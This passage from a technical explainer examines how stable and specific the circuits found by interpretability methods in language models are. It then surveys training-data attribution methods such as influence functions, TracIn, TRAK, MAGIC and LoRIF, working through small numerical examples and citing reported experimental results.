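Suppose one method ranks ten components as A, B, C, D, then six others. Another method ranks them as C, D, A, B, then the same six in the same order. Four components move two places each, so the sum of d² is 16 and ρ = 1 − 96/990 = 0.90. But if each method builds a circuit from its top two components, the circuits are {A, B} and {C, D}, and J is 0. With the top four, J is 1. A high rank correlation can come mostly from components that neither circuit includes.

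The Jaccard index is also lower than many readers expect. Two circuits of 100 components that share 50 have an index of 50/150, or 0.33. If the circuits differ in size, the index can't reach 1, even when one contains the other.

### Changing the prompts

Méloux and colleagues measured how much the exact effect of each connection in gpt2-small varies from prompt to prompt on IOI and Greater-Than. They divided the standard deviation of the effect by the size of its average. This ratio, called the coefficient of variation, was often around 0.5, so an effect that averages 0.4 would typically differ from that average by about 0.2. For EAP scores, the ratio was often above 1.

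Averaging over many prompts reduces this variation. With a ratio of 1 and 100 independent prompts, the average is accurate to within about 10%, which is enough to distinguish a connection that scores 0.9 from one that scores 0.1, but not to order many connections with nearly equal scores. The selection step then has to include some of these and exclude others. Méloux and colleagues think this is where small fluctuations produce visibly different circuits.

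To test whole circuits, they created 100 versions of each dataset by randomly sampling its prompts with replacement. They ran EAP-IG on each version and computed the Jaccard index for every pair of circuits. They also repeated this with newly generated prompts. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's.

| Task and model | Resampled prompts: error | Jaccard | New prompts: error | Jaccard |
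|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.74 |
| Greater-Than, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.51 |
| IOI, gpt2-small | 0.11 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.88 |
| IOI, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.86 |
| IOI, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.76 |
| Verb agreement, gpt2-small | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| Verb agreement, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
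| Verb agreement, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

The average Jaccard index was 0.56 with resampled prompts, 0.79 with new prompts and 0.80 with paraphrased prompts, but the paraphrasing test left out the verb-agreement task. On the five combinations that all three tests included, the averages were 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80, respectively.

Surprisingly, resampling the same prompts changed the circuits more than writing new ones did. Méloux and colleagues suggest that individual connections vary with sampling noise, while the general mechanism is less sensitive to changes in the prompts. This doesn't explain why the error for IOI in Llama-3.2-1B was 0.66 in one test and 0.15 in the other, so the tests probably differed in some other way too.

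Some of the low overlaps are weak evidence about good circuits. With resampled prompts, the IOI circuits for the two Llama models gave a different answer from the model about two-thirds of the time, and there is no reason to expect failed circuits to resemble each other. High overlaps can also mislead. The perfect score for verb agreement in gpt2-small comes from circuits with a single connection, and the verb-agreement circuits in the Llama models were fairly stable but wrong on at least three-quarters of prompts. The Greater-Than results are better evidence of instability, because those circuits matched the model on 79% of prompts but overlapped by only 0.33 to 0.42.

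Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose calling a circuit stable only if its average index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. In the table, only the single-connection circuit meets this standard.

### Changing the settings

The same team kept the data fixed and tried seven configurations for each task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. They compared each circuit with the most central of the seven, which they call the median circuit. For Greater-Than, the median circuit had 28 connections and came from running EAP-IG with summed scores and average activations as replacements.

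Using activations from corrupted prompts as replacements instead gave a circuit of 16 connections. The reported index of 0.571 equals 16/28, so the median circuit, which has 28 connections, must contain all 16. Also taking the median of the scores instead of the sum gave a circuit of 10 connections and an index of 0.086. That index reflects both changes, and it couldn't have been higher than 0.36 for circuits of 10 and 28 connections. Still, it equals 3/35, so only three of the ten connections were also in the median circuit.

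These two circuits had similar errors, 0.20 and 0.19, but that may not mean the model has several equally good circuits for the task. The error seems to have depended more on the replacement value than on which connections the circuit kept. All five configurations that used corrupted prompts had an error of 0.20, with circuits of 10 to 23 connections. For IOI, the same five all had an error of 0.69, with circuits of 3 to 12 connections. Comparing the circuits with an empty one, as MIB does, would show whether the connections contributed anything.

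The strength of the corruption also affected the results. In gpt2-small, the team added random noise to prompts at nine strengths from 0.01 to 5, and the overlap between circuits varied most at about 0.2. Changing the strength partly changes the question, since the components that respond to a slight disturbance may not be the ones that respond to a large one.

When the team varied several settings together, they found 330 circuits for Greater-Than in gpt2-small. Of the model's 32,491 connections, only 464 appeared in any of them. The most common connection was in 91.5% of the circuits, but only 94 connections were in at least 30%. The circuits therefore left out mostly the same connections but overlapped much less in the ones they included. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the Jaccard index could hide a stable core of connections, because it gives every connection the same weight.

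### Changing the scoring method

Li and Subramani used EAP-IG and RelP to score the same components on the same examples, across five models and six tasks. The average rank correlation between the two methods was 0.36. The correlation was highest in the two Llama models, at 0.39 to 0.61, and lowest in the two Gemma models, at 0.13 to 0.42.

The circuits agreed even less. For the same task, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.23 when they consisted of heads and MLP blocks, and 0.16 when they consisted of neurons. EAP-IG circuits of heads and MLP blocks for different tasks had an average index of 0.56, so switching the method changed the circuit more than switching the task did. For IOI in Gemma 2 2B, MLP blocks made up 95% of the EAP-IG circuit but only 19% of the RelP circuit.

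Li and Subramani computed RelP's scores on the corrupted prompt alone, while EAP-IG averages over several points. Some of the disagreement may come from this difference rather than from RelP's propagation rules.

### Do the same components recur, and do they serve only one task?

A circuit that describes how a model does a task should be consistent, with mostly the same components on every example. It should also be specific, so that removing it hurts the model's performance on that task more than removing another task's circuit would. Li and Subramani tested both properties.

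They ranked the components separately on each of 1,000 examples per task and kept the top 10% each time. A task's circuit consisted of every component that appeared in at least half of that task's lists. They measured consistency as the average share of an example's list that the task's circuit covered. To measure specificity, they set the circuit to zero, recorded the fall in accuracy on 200 other examples, and subtracted the average fall caused by removing each of the other five tasks' circuits.

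| Unit | Share of an example's list covered (EAP-IG / RelP) | Extra damage to own task, in points (EAP-IG / RelP) |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | 88.6% / 78.4% | 0.7 / 5.4 |
| Neurons | 3.9% / 4.5% | 29.4 / 26.8 |

Circuits of heads and MLP blocks were consistent but not specific, and the reverse was true of neuron circuits. The 10% cut-off partly explains both results for heads and MLP blocks. On addition, EAP-IG's top 10% contained on average 23.7 of the 26 MLP blocks in Gemma 2 2B, and all 28 in Llama-3.2-3B. Lists that include nearly every MLP block must look alike, and setting all those blocks to zero would probably hurt performance on any task.

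Li and Subramani also ran a test using only the components that appeared on every example's list. They separated components shared by two tasks from those exclusive to one. Removing a task's exclusive components generally damaged other tasks as much as that task. Addition was the exception. When its exclusive components were removed, addition lost 95% of its accuracy, while the other tasks lost 25%.

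Ablating with averages instead of zeros slightly increased the extra damage to a circuit's own task, to 1.6 and 6.9 points for heads and MLP blocks and to 36.1 and 30.7 points for neurons. The contrast therefore doesn't depend on zero ablation. Sparse-autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent.

The pattern doesn't hold for every task. Removing the neurons that recurred on IOI didn't reduce accuracy. In Gemma 2 2B, removing the recurring sparse-autoencoder features also had no effect, but removing each example's own top features made the right name far less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that identify the name differ between examples.

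### Do modular task neurons contradict this?

In August 2026, *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* reported that groups of related tasks rely on the same neurons. The study covered six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters and 46 tasks in language and in formal, physical and social reasoning. For each task, it selected the 0.1% of neurons that ranked highest by attribution patching, which was between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons per model.

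The average Jaccard index was 12.9% for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for two tasks in different domains. The researchers then disabled one task's neurons while the model did another task, by replacing their activations with those from a version of the second task's prompt that had a different answer. Accuracy fell by 25.9% on average if both tasks belonged to the same domain, and by 2.5% if they didn't. The drop was largest for formal reasoning (32.0% within the domain and 3.0% outside it) and smallest for social reasoning (7.9% and 2.0%).

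Tasks in the same domain share vocabulary as well as a type of reasoning, and the shared vocabulary alone could make their neurons overlap. As a check, the researchers ran the analysis on GPT-2, which can represent the words but can't do the reasoning tasks. The analysis separated language from everything else but didn't separate the three kinds of reasoning. The pattern of overlaps was also similar across the six large models, with an average Kendall's τ of 0.70. Individual neurons can't be matched between models, so this value measures agreement about which tasks share neurons.

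The August study doesn't conflict with Li and Subramani's results. Both found that neurons are fairly specific. The August study added up each neuron's scores over all the examples in a task and never measured how often a neuron recurs, so the two only seem to disagree about consistency. A total can rank an inconsistent neuron above a consistent one. Over ten examples, a neuron that scores 10 on one and 0 on the rest totals 10, while a neuron that scores 0.5 on all ten totals 5.

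Both sets of results would make sense if a few important neurons recur across many examples while most change from one example to the next. Li and Subramani found that removing the few recurring neurons seriously hurt performance on most tasks, even though they made up only about 4% of an example's list. The August study found that neurons chosen on one task were also needed for related tasks, which would be hard to explain if every example used different neurons. Consistency might also be higher in larger models. Li and Subramani tested no models above four billion parameters and say the trade-off could disappear at larger scale.

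### Stable rankings that fail

Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, compared how stable rankings are with how much damage results from acting on them. They ranked rows of weights in five models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. A row is the set of weights that produces one output number in an attention or MLP layer, and setting it to zero turns off that output. If a ranking is good, zeroing the lowest rows should do little harm, while zeroing the highest should ruin the model.

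They tested seven rankings: random order, weight size, average activation strength, Wanda, AttnLRP, integrated gradients, and an average of the ranks from the last two. Wanda is a pruning score that multiplies the size of each weight by the typical size of its input. To measure stability, they computed each data-based ranking from 8 short texts and again from 128. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

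| Ranking | Rank correlation, 8 and 128 texts | Perplexity without the lowest 30% | Perplexity without the highest 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | – | 762,286 | 645,432 |
| Weight size | – | 1,050,000 | 2,030,000 |
| Wanda | 0.9998 | 360,083 | 976,078 |
| Average activation | 0.994 | 139,874 | 930,749 |
| AttnLRP | 0.913 | 830 | 8,320,000 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 98 | 1,400,000 |
| Average of the last two | 0.945 | 66 | 1,540,000 |

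A ranking can be stable without showing which rows the model depends on. Wanda and average activation gave almost the same ranking from 8 texts as from 128, but removing their lowest-ranked rows destroyed the model. AttnLRP's ranking was the least stable, yet removing its lowest-ranked rows did far less damage. Ranking by weight size uses no text, so the ranking of a given model never changes, but removing the lowest-ranked rows did more damage than removing random ones.

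The team summarizes each ranking by subtracting the middle perplexity column from the last one. This difference isn't very informative, because removing the top-ranked 30% ruins the model under every ranking, including the random one. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a model that gave every token the same probability would have a perplexity of about 128,000. A difference between one million and eight million has little practical meaning.

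Removing only 5% of the rows gives a better comparison. In Llama-3.2-1B, removing the lowest-ranked 5% raised perplexity from 16.5 to 21 with AttnLRP, 25 with integrated gradients, 430 with average activation and 13,100 with weight size. Removing the highest-ranked 5% raised it to 387,000 with AttnLRP, 260,000 with integrated gradients and 298,000 with average activation. AttnLRP and integrated gradients were therefore much better than the other two methods at finding rows the model could do without, but not clearly better than average activation at finding rows whose removal ruins it.

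Removing many rows did harm even when the methods ranked them lowest. Without the lowest 30%, Llama-3.1-8B averaged at best 39% on eight standard tests, compared with 67% when intact and about 30% for the ruined versions. The better method also varied with the model: removing AttnLRP's lowest 30% did less harm than removing that of integrated gradients in the two smallest models, but more harm in the other three.

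In a second experiment, removing rows chosen by either method made models refuse more harmful requests, even though the methods chose mostly different rows. Their top 1% of rows had a Jaccard index of 3% to 6%, higher than the roughly 0.5% expected from two random selections of that size. Different removals can therefore cause the same change in behaviour, but this doesn't show that the unaltered model uses several mechanisms for that behaviour. Eswar and colleagues say they did not test whether any of the rows were necessary.

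### What can agreement show?

Low overlap between circuits can result from noise or from redundancy in the model. In the earlier example, output = max(A, B) + 0.2C with all three components at 1, suppose the behaviour persists as long as the output is at least 1.1. The circuits {A, C} and {B, C} both give 1.2, but their Jaccard index is only 0.33. More prompts should reduce disagreement caused by sampling noise, but they wouldn't make these two circuits converge, because neither is a mistake. Méloux and colleagues say they can't tell from their results how much of the instability comes from each cause.

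In either case, a researcher who has found one of these circuits can't claim to have found the only one. The two circuits also show that neither A nor B is indispensable, because {A, C} works with B ablated and the other circuit works with A ablated.

High overlap doesn't show that the selected components are the ones the model needs. A pruning procedure that always tests A before B will return {B, C} on every dataset, with a Jaccard index of 1, even though the model doesn't need B. Different methods can also agree because they miss the same components. For example, self-repair can cause them all to miss A and B.

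Component C is in both circuits, so it is a good candidate for an indispensable component, but there might be a third circuit without it that neither search found. Ablating C directly lowers the output to 1.0, which settles whether C is indispensable for this input. A researcher who can run only a few ablations could therefore sensibly start with the components that recur across methods and datasets.

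## How are training examples ranked without retraining the model?

Ablating component C in the last example takes a single run of the model. Removing a training example takes a whole new training run, so researchers rely even more on estimates. For a query q, such as a test question or a sentence that the model wrote, and a set S of one or more training examples, they want to know

Δ(S) = m(θ(D without S)) − m(θ(D))

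As before, θ(D) is the model trained on the dataset D. The measure m is usually the model's loss on the query, so a positive Δ means that the examples helped.

### Influence is not resemblance

Suppose a model says that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, note that dozens of differently worded articles may state this fact. A search tool can find them, and each is a valid source. But deleting any one article would probably change nothing, because the model could still learn the fact from the rest. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, use "corroborative" for methods that match texts to an output and "contributive" for methods that estimate the effect of removing training data.

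Word overlap doesn't guarantee influence either. Yu and colleagues taught a language model invented functions, each of which always returns the same value, then asked it to complete sentences such as "The output of f2(67) is". They also trained it on distractors, documents written in exactly this form but about a different function, so these documents don't supply the answer.

*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for ranking methods, classifies two popular kinds of search as "non-attribution" baselines. BM25 ranks documents by the words they share with the query, and representation similarity compares the model's internal activations on the document and the query. Both can still find influential examples, since a document that teaches a fact often uses the same rare names as a question about it.

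### The influence function

*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applies a tool from classical statistics to this problem. The method estimates how the model would change if a training example were given slightly more or less weight, rather than deleted.

Let J(θ) be the average loss over n training examples, and suppose that training finds the weights that minimise it. Now give example z a small extra weight ε. At the new minimum, the total gradient is zero:

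∇J(θ) + ε g_z = 0

Here g_z is the gradient of the loss on z with respect to the model's weights. Differentiating this equation with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives

H · (dθ/dε) + g_z = 0, so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ g_z

H is the Hessian of the average loss, which this time describes curvature with respect to the weights, not an activation. Removing z means setting ε to −1/n, so the weights change by about (1/n) H⁻¹ g_z. Multiplying by g_q, the gradient of the measure on the query, gives the influence estimate:

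Δ(z) ≈ (1/n) g_q · H⁻¹ g_z

An example that the model already fits perfectly has a gradient of zero and therefore no estimated influence. The inverse curvature H⁻¹ accounts for what Koh and Liang call the "resistance" of the other training examples. The weights move much further in directions where the other examples' losses hardly change than in directions where those losses rise steeply.

Leaving out the curvature term, H⁻¹, can reverse an example's apparent effect. Koh and Liang trained a simple classifier to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. Without H⁻¹, every training image of a 7 seemed to help the classifier recognise a particular 7. This happened because pixel values are never negative, so any two images overlap. With H⁻¹ included, many of the 7s turned out to be harmful.

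### A model that is only an average

Take a model with a single weight θ and a loss of ½(θ − z)² on each number z. Training it on 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 sets θ to their mean, 4. The gradient for the number 10 is 4 − 10 = −6, and the curvature is 1. If the measure is θ itself, then g_q is also 1 and

Δ(10) ≈ (1/5) × 1 × (−6) = −1.2

The mean of the other four numbers is 2.5, so the true effect is −1.5. To see where the gap comes from, let the number 10 have a weight w that falls from 1 to 0:

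θ(w) = (10 + 10w)/(4 + w), with slope 30/(4 + w)²

The slope is 1.2 at w = 1 but 1.875 at w = 0, because each unit of weight moves the mean more when the total weight is smaller. The influence function uses the slope at w = 1 for the whole distance from w = 1 to w = 0, as attribution patching does with an activation. For a mean of n numbers, the estimate is (n − 1)/n of the true effect, so the error almost disappears in a dataset of a million numbers.

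The error can be larger when a group is removed, because the method adds up the separate estimates. The model fits the number 4 exactly, so the estimated effect of removing 4 is zero, which is correct when it is the only number removed. The estimate for removing both 4 and 10 is therefore still −1.2, but the mean of the remaining numbers, 1, 2 and 3, is 2, so the true effect is −2.

The choice of m can also add error. Suppose m is the loss on a test value of 3, which starts at 0.5. The influence function again predicts a change of −1.2, which would make the loss negative, and that is impossible. The true loss after removing 10 is 0.125.

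### What changes in a neural network

The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training reached it. A neural network's loss usually has many minima, and developers often stop training before reaching any of them. The Hessian may then have directions with zero or negative curvature, in which case the formula no longer holds.

Researchers therefore replace H with the Gauss-Newton matrix, an approximation that never has negative curvature, and add a small constant λ, called damping, to the curvature in every direction. If the curvature is 1 in one direction and 0.001 in another, the inverses are 1 and 1,000, so the nearly flat direction dominates the score. Damping of 0.1 reduces the inverses to about 0.9 and 9.9.

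Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, identify five differences between such an estimate and actual retraining:

- Retraining starts from random weights and may end at a different minimum, while the influence function describes small moves from the trained model.
- Damping penalises moves away from the trained weights.
- If training stopped early, further training would change the model even with no example removed.
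- The estimate follows a straight line, as in the example of the mean.
- Software computes H⁻¹ g only approximately.

In experiments by Bae and colleagues, the starting point, the damping and the early stop accounted for most of the mismatch. They argue that these three are not errors, because the influence function correctly estimates how the trained model would change if an example were given less weight while the model's own weights and predictions were kept close to what they were. They call this the proximal Bregman response function, and say it can still identify mislabelled or influential examples. This is a reasonable defence of using the method to clean a dataset, but not of using it to predict what the model would have been like without the example.

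### Curvature for large language models

A model with p weights has a Hessian with p² entries, far too many to store. Koh and Liang avoid computing it by repeating the update

v ← g_q + (I − H) v

which approaches H⁻¹ g_q if the curvature is between 0 and 1. With g_q = 1 and H = 0.5, the successive values are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on towards 2. Each update needs only the product of H and v, and software can estimate this product from one training example at a time. The researcher does this once per query, then multiplies the result by the gradient of every training example.

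*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) approximates the damped Gauss-Newton matrix using a method called EK-FAC. EK-FAC treats each layer separately, so it ignores any curvature that involves two layers at once. It builds each layer's curvature from two much smaller matrices, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. A layer in GPT-2 small with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs has 2.4 million weights, so its full curvature matrix would have 5.6 trillion entries. The two smaller matrices have 10 million entries in total.

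Computing the gradients of the training examples then takes most of the time. EK-FAC usually recomputes them for each new batch of queries. In tests in *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026), this took 20 hours for 487 queries and 233,000 training sequences in GPT-2 small.

### Adding up gradients along the training run

TracIn, which Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, needs no curvature. It follows from a single training step. If the model takes a step on example z with learning rate η, its weights change by −η g_z, so its loss on the query changes by about −η g_q · g_z. A positive product means that the step reduced the loss. TracIn adds up these products over the training run, usually at a few saved copies of the model, called checkpoints:

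TracIn(z, q) = the sum over checkpoints c of η_c g_q(θ_c) · g_z(θ_c)

The amount of computation grows with the number of checkpoints, since each one requires a gradient for every training example. To reduce this, Garima and colleagues also use only some of the model's layers.

Two identical examples can have different effects if the model trains on them at different times. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) notes that tracking every training step would capture this difference, but that the checkpoint version always gives identical examples the same score.

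TracIn also doesn't estimate a removal effect, even when it follows every step. If the average model starts at 0 and trains for two steps with a learning rate of 0.5, using the average gradient of all five numbers, it moves to 2 and then to 3. The number 10 contributes 0.5 × (10 − 0)/5 = 1 to the first step and 0.5 × (10 − 2)/5 = 0.8 to the second, 1.8 in total. Without its contributions, the model would end at 1.6 instead of 3, so the removal effect is −1.4. If training continued after the model settled at 4, the number 10 would contribute 0.6 per step and the other numbers would cancel it, so its total would grow without limit while its removal effect stayed at −1.5.

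Researchers often use only the last checkpoint, according to *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024). This version, called GradDot, is the influence function without the curvature. It overrates outliers with very large gradients, so some researchers first divide each gradient by its length.

### Projected gradients

Each training example has one gradient entry per weight, so storing the full gradients for a large dataset would take an enormous amount of space. TRAK, a method from 2023, multiplies each gradient by a random matrix that compresses it to far fewer numbers. Random projections of this kind roughly preserve dot products, which are all that the score needs. With tildes marking projected gradients, and G for the matrix that has one row for each training example's projected gradient, the score is

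score(z, q) = g̃_q · (GᵀG + λI)⁻¹ g̃_z

TRAK projects gradients into a smaller space and computes the influence function there, using Gauss-Newton curvature. It can average scores over several trained models. With k models, N training examples and n queries, it computes k(N + n) gradients. The researcher can store the projected training gradients and reuse them for later queries, which EK-FAC doesn't allow.

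For a large layer, even the random matrix takes up a lot of memory, so TrackStar and a similar method called LoGRA use two small matrices instead. A layer's gradient is a table with one column for each input and one row for each output, and the two matrices shrink its width and height separately. Shrinking both sides of the GPT-2 layer's gradient by a factor of eight leaves 96 × 384 = 36,864 numbers instead of 2.4 million. TrackStar also makes other changes, such as rescaling gradients, that are meant to help trace facts.

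The choice of loss also affects any score based on gradients. The usual loss for a token to which the model gives probability p is −log p. Yu and colleagues compare it with the negative log-odds, −log[p/(1 − p)], and show that

gradient of the usual loss = (1 − p) × gradient of the negative log-odds

If the model is 99% sure of a token, the usual loss gives that token a gradient one hundredth the size that the negative log-odds would give. A document's score combines all its tokens, so the few that state a fact can count for very little once the model has learned the fact well. Yu and colleagues recommend using the negative log-odds instead and averaging the scores of only the highest-scoring tokens.

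Reversing the roles of query and training example also saves computation. The influence formula is symmetric, so changing the weights along H⁻¹ g_q and measuring the loss on z gives the same first-order score if q and z are swapped. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) train one copy of the model for ten steps towards a generated text and another for ten steps away from it. They rank training examples by how much their losses differ between the two copies. Each query requires running both copies on the training data, but no gradients for individual training examples. The ranking ignores the sign of the difference, so it doesn't distinguish helpful examples from harmful ones.

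### Learning from many retrained models

Datamodels, which Ilyas and others introduced in 2022, do involve retraining, but not once for every example. The researcher trains many models on random subsets of the data and records each model's output on the query. A linear regression then predicts the output from the list of examples included:

predicted output for subset S = b + the sum of β_i over all examples i in S

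The coefficient β_i is the score of example i. Once fitted, the formula predicts the result of any removal with a sum. It doesn't require gradients or a single minimum, but it assumes that the effects of different examples roughly add up.

The score also depends on the size of the subsets. The five numbers have ten subsets of three. The six that contain 10 have an average mean of 5, and the other four have an average mean of 2.5. Including 10 therefore raises the model by 2.5 on average, although removing it from the full dataset lowers the model by only 1.5.

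Data Shapley, which Ghorbani and Zou proposed in 2019, applies the Shapley value to training examples, so it averages each example's effect over subsets of every size. Suppose a model with no data outputs 0. Adding the number 10 to an empty dataset raises the output by 10, and adding it to one, two, three or four of the other numbers raises the output by an average of 3.75, 2.5, 1.875 or 1.5, respectively. The Shapley value is the average of these five increases, 3.925, or 98% of the full model's output. As with Mixtral's experts, most of this credit comes from subsets that nobody would use, so the value is a poor estimate of the effect of removing a single example.

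Even with sampled subsets, both methods need far too many training runs for a large language model.

### Differentiating through the whole training run

MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom's method, computes the influence function of the training process without assuming that training reached a minimum. Training is a sequence of differentiable updates, so the chain rule gives the exact slope of the final measure with respect to each example's weight.

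The computation starts with the gradient of the measure at the final model and works back through the training steps. At each step, it

1. reloads the model's state and the batch of examples used
2. calculates how much each example's weight affected the final measure through that step
3. works out how sensitive the final measure is to the state before that step.

Adding up the results of the second operation over all steps gives each example's score.

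In the two-step example, the number 10 pushed the model up by 1 in the first step and by 0.8 in the second. The second step moves the model halfway to 4, so it halves any difference left by the first. MAGIC therefore computes 0.5 × 1 + 0.8 = 1.3 and predicts that removing the example would have an effect of −1.3. This is much closer to the true effect of −1.4 than the −1.8 implied by TracIn's total. The remaining gap of 0.1 again comes from assuming that the model changes linearly with the example's weight.

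Storing every state of a long training run would take too much space, so the algorithm saves only some states and recomputes the rest. For T training steps, it takes about T + T log T steps of computation and keeps about log T states in memory. In practice, each query takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. In Ilyas and Engstrom's test on a small image classifier, MAGIC took 15 minutes on one GPU to answer one query, and TRAK and EK-FAC were 20 to 100 times slower. With many queries, TRAK and EK-FAC are faster, because they reuse most of their computation while MAGIC repeats all of its computation for each query.

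*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of backward computations needed for many queries. One backward computation can score either a single query or a weighted combination of queries. If only 10 backward computations are available for 100 queries, for example, the method measures 10 well-chosen combinations and estimates each query's scores from those. An extra forward computation for each combination shows how much of it belongs to each query. The MAGE version chooses combinations that capture as much of the total influence as possible, while SPELL gives every query equal importance, however large its scores.

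MAGIC also requires smooth training, meaning that a small change in an example's weight must not change the slope abruptly. Many standard training procedures aren't smooth. Ilyas and Engstrom found that they could often fix this by training for a few hundred steps first and treating the result as the starting point, but MAGIC then can't score the examples used in those steps.

Long training runs can also make the scores overflow. Lee and colleagues applied MAGIC to a language model with 86 million parameters, trained for 30,518 steps. The gradient that the method carries backwards grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step. Even at 0.4%, this compounds to a factor of about 10^53 over the full run, and 44.7% of the scores overflowed. Capping the gradient kept the scores finite, but they predicted the results of retraining poorly. The team then scored short windows of training, typically 100 steps from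 a saved checkpoint. This worked far better, but it covers only the examples in each window.

### Storing more with LoRIF

Projection methods give more accurate scores when they keep more numbers per gradient, but the gradients then take more storage and more time to load. In one test of LoGRA on GPT-2 small, loading stored gradients took 96% of the time needed to answer a batch of queries. The curvature matrix grows even faster, with the square of the number of values kept per gradient. LoRIF (Low-Rank Influence Functions) compresses both the stored gradients and the curvature matrix.

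A projected gradient for one layer is a table of d₂ rows and d₁ columns. LoRIF approximates it as the product of a column of d₂ numbers and a row of d₁ numbers, or as the sum of c such products for higher accuracy. If both sides of the GPT-2 layer are reduced by a factor of four, the table is 768 by 192 and has 147,456 entries, while a single column and row have 960 in total.

A dense curvature matrix for the same layer would take up about 87 gigabytes. LoRIF stores only the r directions in which the training gradients vary most, which take up 2.4 gigabytes when r = 4,096. The inverse curvature is 1/(σ_i² + λ) in a stored direction with strength σ_i, and 1/λ in every other direction.

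One pair approximates a single gradient only crudely, capturing 30% to 39% of the projected gradient's squared size in GPT-2 small and OLMo-3-7B. But the space saved allows a much larger projection, and Li and colleagues found that this improved the scores more than using the same space for extra pairs. The table shows the resources needed for 1,000 queries on the data used to fine-tune two larger models.

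| Model and data | Method | Length of projected gradient (LoGRA = 1) | Storage | Time for 1,000 queries | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B, 2.2 million examples | LoGRA | 1 | 1,639 GiB | 782 s | 68 hours |
| | LoRIF | 1 | 81 GiB | 36 s | 68 hours |
| | LoRIF | 64 | 647 GiB | 470 s | 72 hours |
| Apertus-70B, 3.8 million examples | LoGRA | 1 | 1,815 GiB | 1,088 s | 180 hours |
| | LoRIF | 4 | 334 GiB | 223 s | 186 hours |
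| | LoRIF | 64 | 1,335 GiB | 844 s | 200 hours |

LoRIF hardly changes the preparation time, because it still computes a gradient for every training example. For OLMo, Li and colleagues cut each example to 1,024 tokens, so 68 hours on one GPU covered at most 2.3 billion tokens. At that rate, a trillion tokens of pre-training text would take more than three years on the same GPU. A developer could divide the work among many GPUs, but Li and colleagues have so far tested LoRIF on large models only with fine-tuning data.

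### What access does each method need?

All of these methods need the training examples, but they differ in what else they need:

| Method | Weights of the trained model | Checkpoints from training | Training corpus | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions with EK-FAC | yes | no | yes | gradients for all examples, usually recomputed for new queries |
| TracIn | yes | several | yes | learning rates |
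| TRAK, TrackStar, LoRIF | yes, sometimes of several models | no | yes | space for stored gradients |
| Datamodels, Data Shapley | no | no | yes | training code and many training runs |
| MAGIC | yes | some, or a way to recreate them | yes, in the original order | the exact training procedure, including random choices |

Datamodels and Data Shapley describe what the training procedure produces on average, so they don't need the deployed model's weights. MAGIC has the strictest requirements because it describes one particular model.

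Someone who can use a model only through a chat window or a programming interface usually has none of the three. If the developer publishes the weights but not the data, an outsider can compute the query's gradient but has no training examples to compare it with. They can score documents they suspect were in the training data, but the formula also gives scores to texts that weren't. A high score means that training on the text would affect the answer, but it doesn't show that the developer used it.

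Li and colleagues could study OLMo and Apertus without training either model because the developers had released the weights and the fine-tuning data. For most deployed models, only the developer can compute these rankings, and even the developer can't use TracIn without saved checkpoints.

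## How accurate are rankings of training examples?

Even a developer with all the necessary access can check a ranking only by changing the training data and seeing whether the model changes as predicted. The most direct test is leave-one-out retraining, in which the developer removes one example, retrains the model and measures how much it changes. Other tests need fewer training runs but measure that change less directly.

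### Removing one example at a time

Li and colleagues, who developed LoRIF, ran this test on a small scale. They took 1,024 sequences of Wikipedia text and chose 50 of them at random before computing any scores. They then trained GPT-2 small once on all the sequences and once without each of the 50. They did these 51 runs with each of 50 seeds, which set the random choices in training, making 2,550 runs in total. For each of 487 test passages, they ranked the 50 examples by how much removing each one raised the loss, averaged over the seeds, and compared that ranking with the one based on scores.

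The average rank correlation was 0.397 for LoRIF (95% confidence interval 0.385 to 0.408) and 0.365 for LoGRA (0.353 to 0.377), the only other method tested. Both rankings are much better than chance, but both often put examples in the wrong order. The confidence intervals don't overlap, but they reflect only the choice of test passages. A different set of 50 removed examples might have given a different gap.

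The test needs so many seeds because a single example among a thousand usually has a small effect, while chance can change the result a lot. Suppose the true effects of the examples have a standard deviation of 1, and the difference between two training runs also contains random noise with a standard deviation of 5. With one pair of runs per example, the measured effects would correlate with the true effects at only 1/√(1 + 25), or 0.20. Averaging over 50 pairs reduces the noise to 5/√50, or 0.71, and raises the correlation to 0.82, which is the score that even a perfect method would get. Li and colleagues report only seed-averaged results, so it is unclear how high a perfect ranking would have scored in their test.

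They also reduced noise by pairing the runs. Within each seed, all runs had the same starting weights and the same batches, except that removing an example left its batch with seven sequences instead of eight. Testing all 232,585 sequences in their full training set this way would still take more than 11 million runs.

### Effects that an average hides

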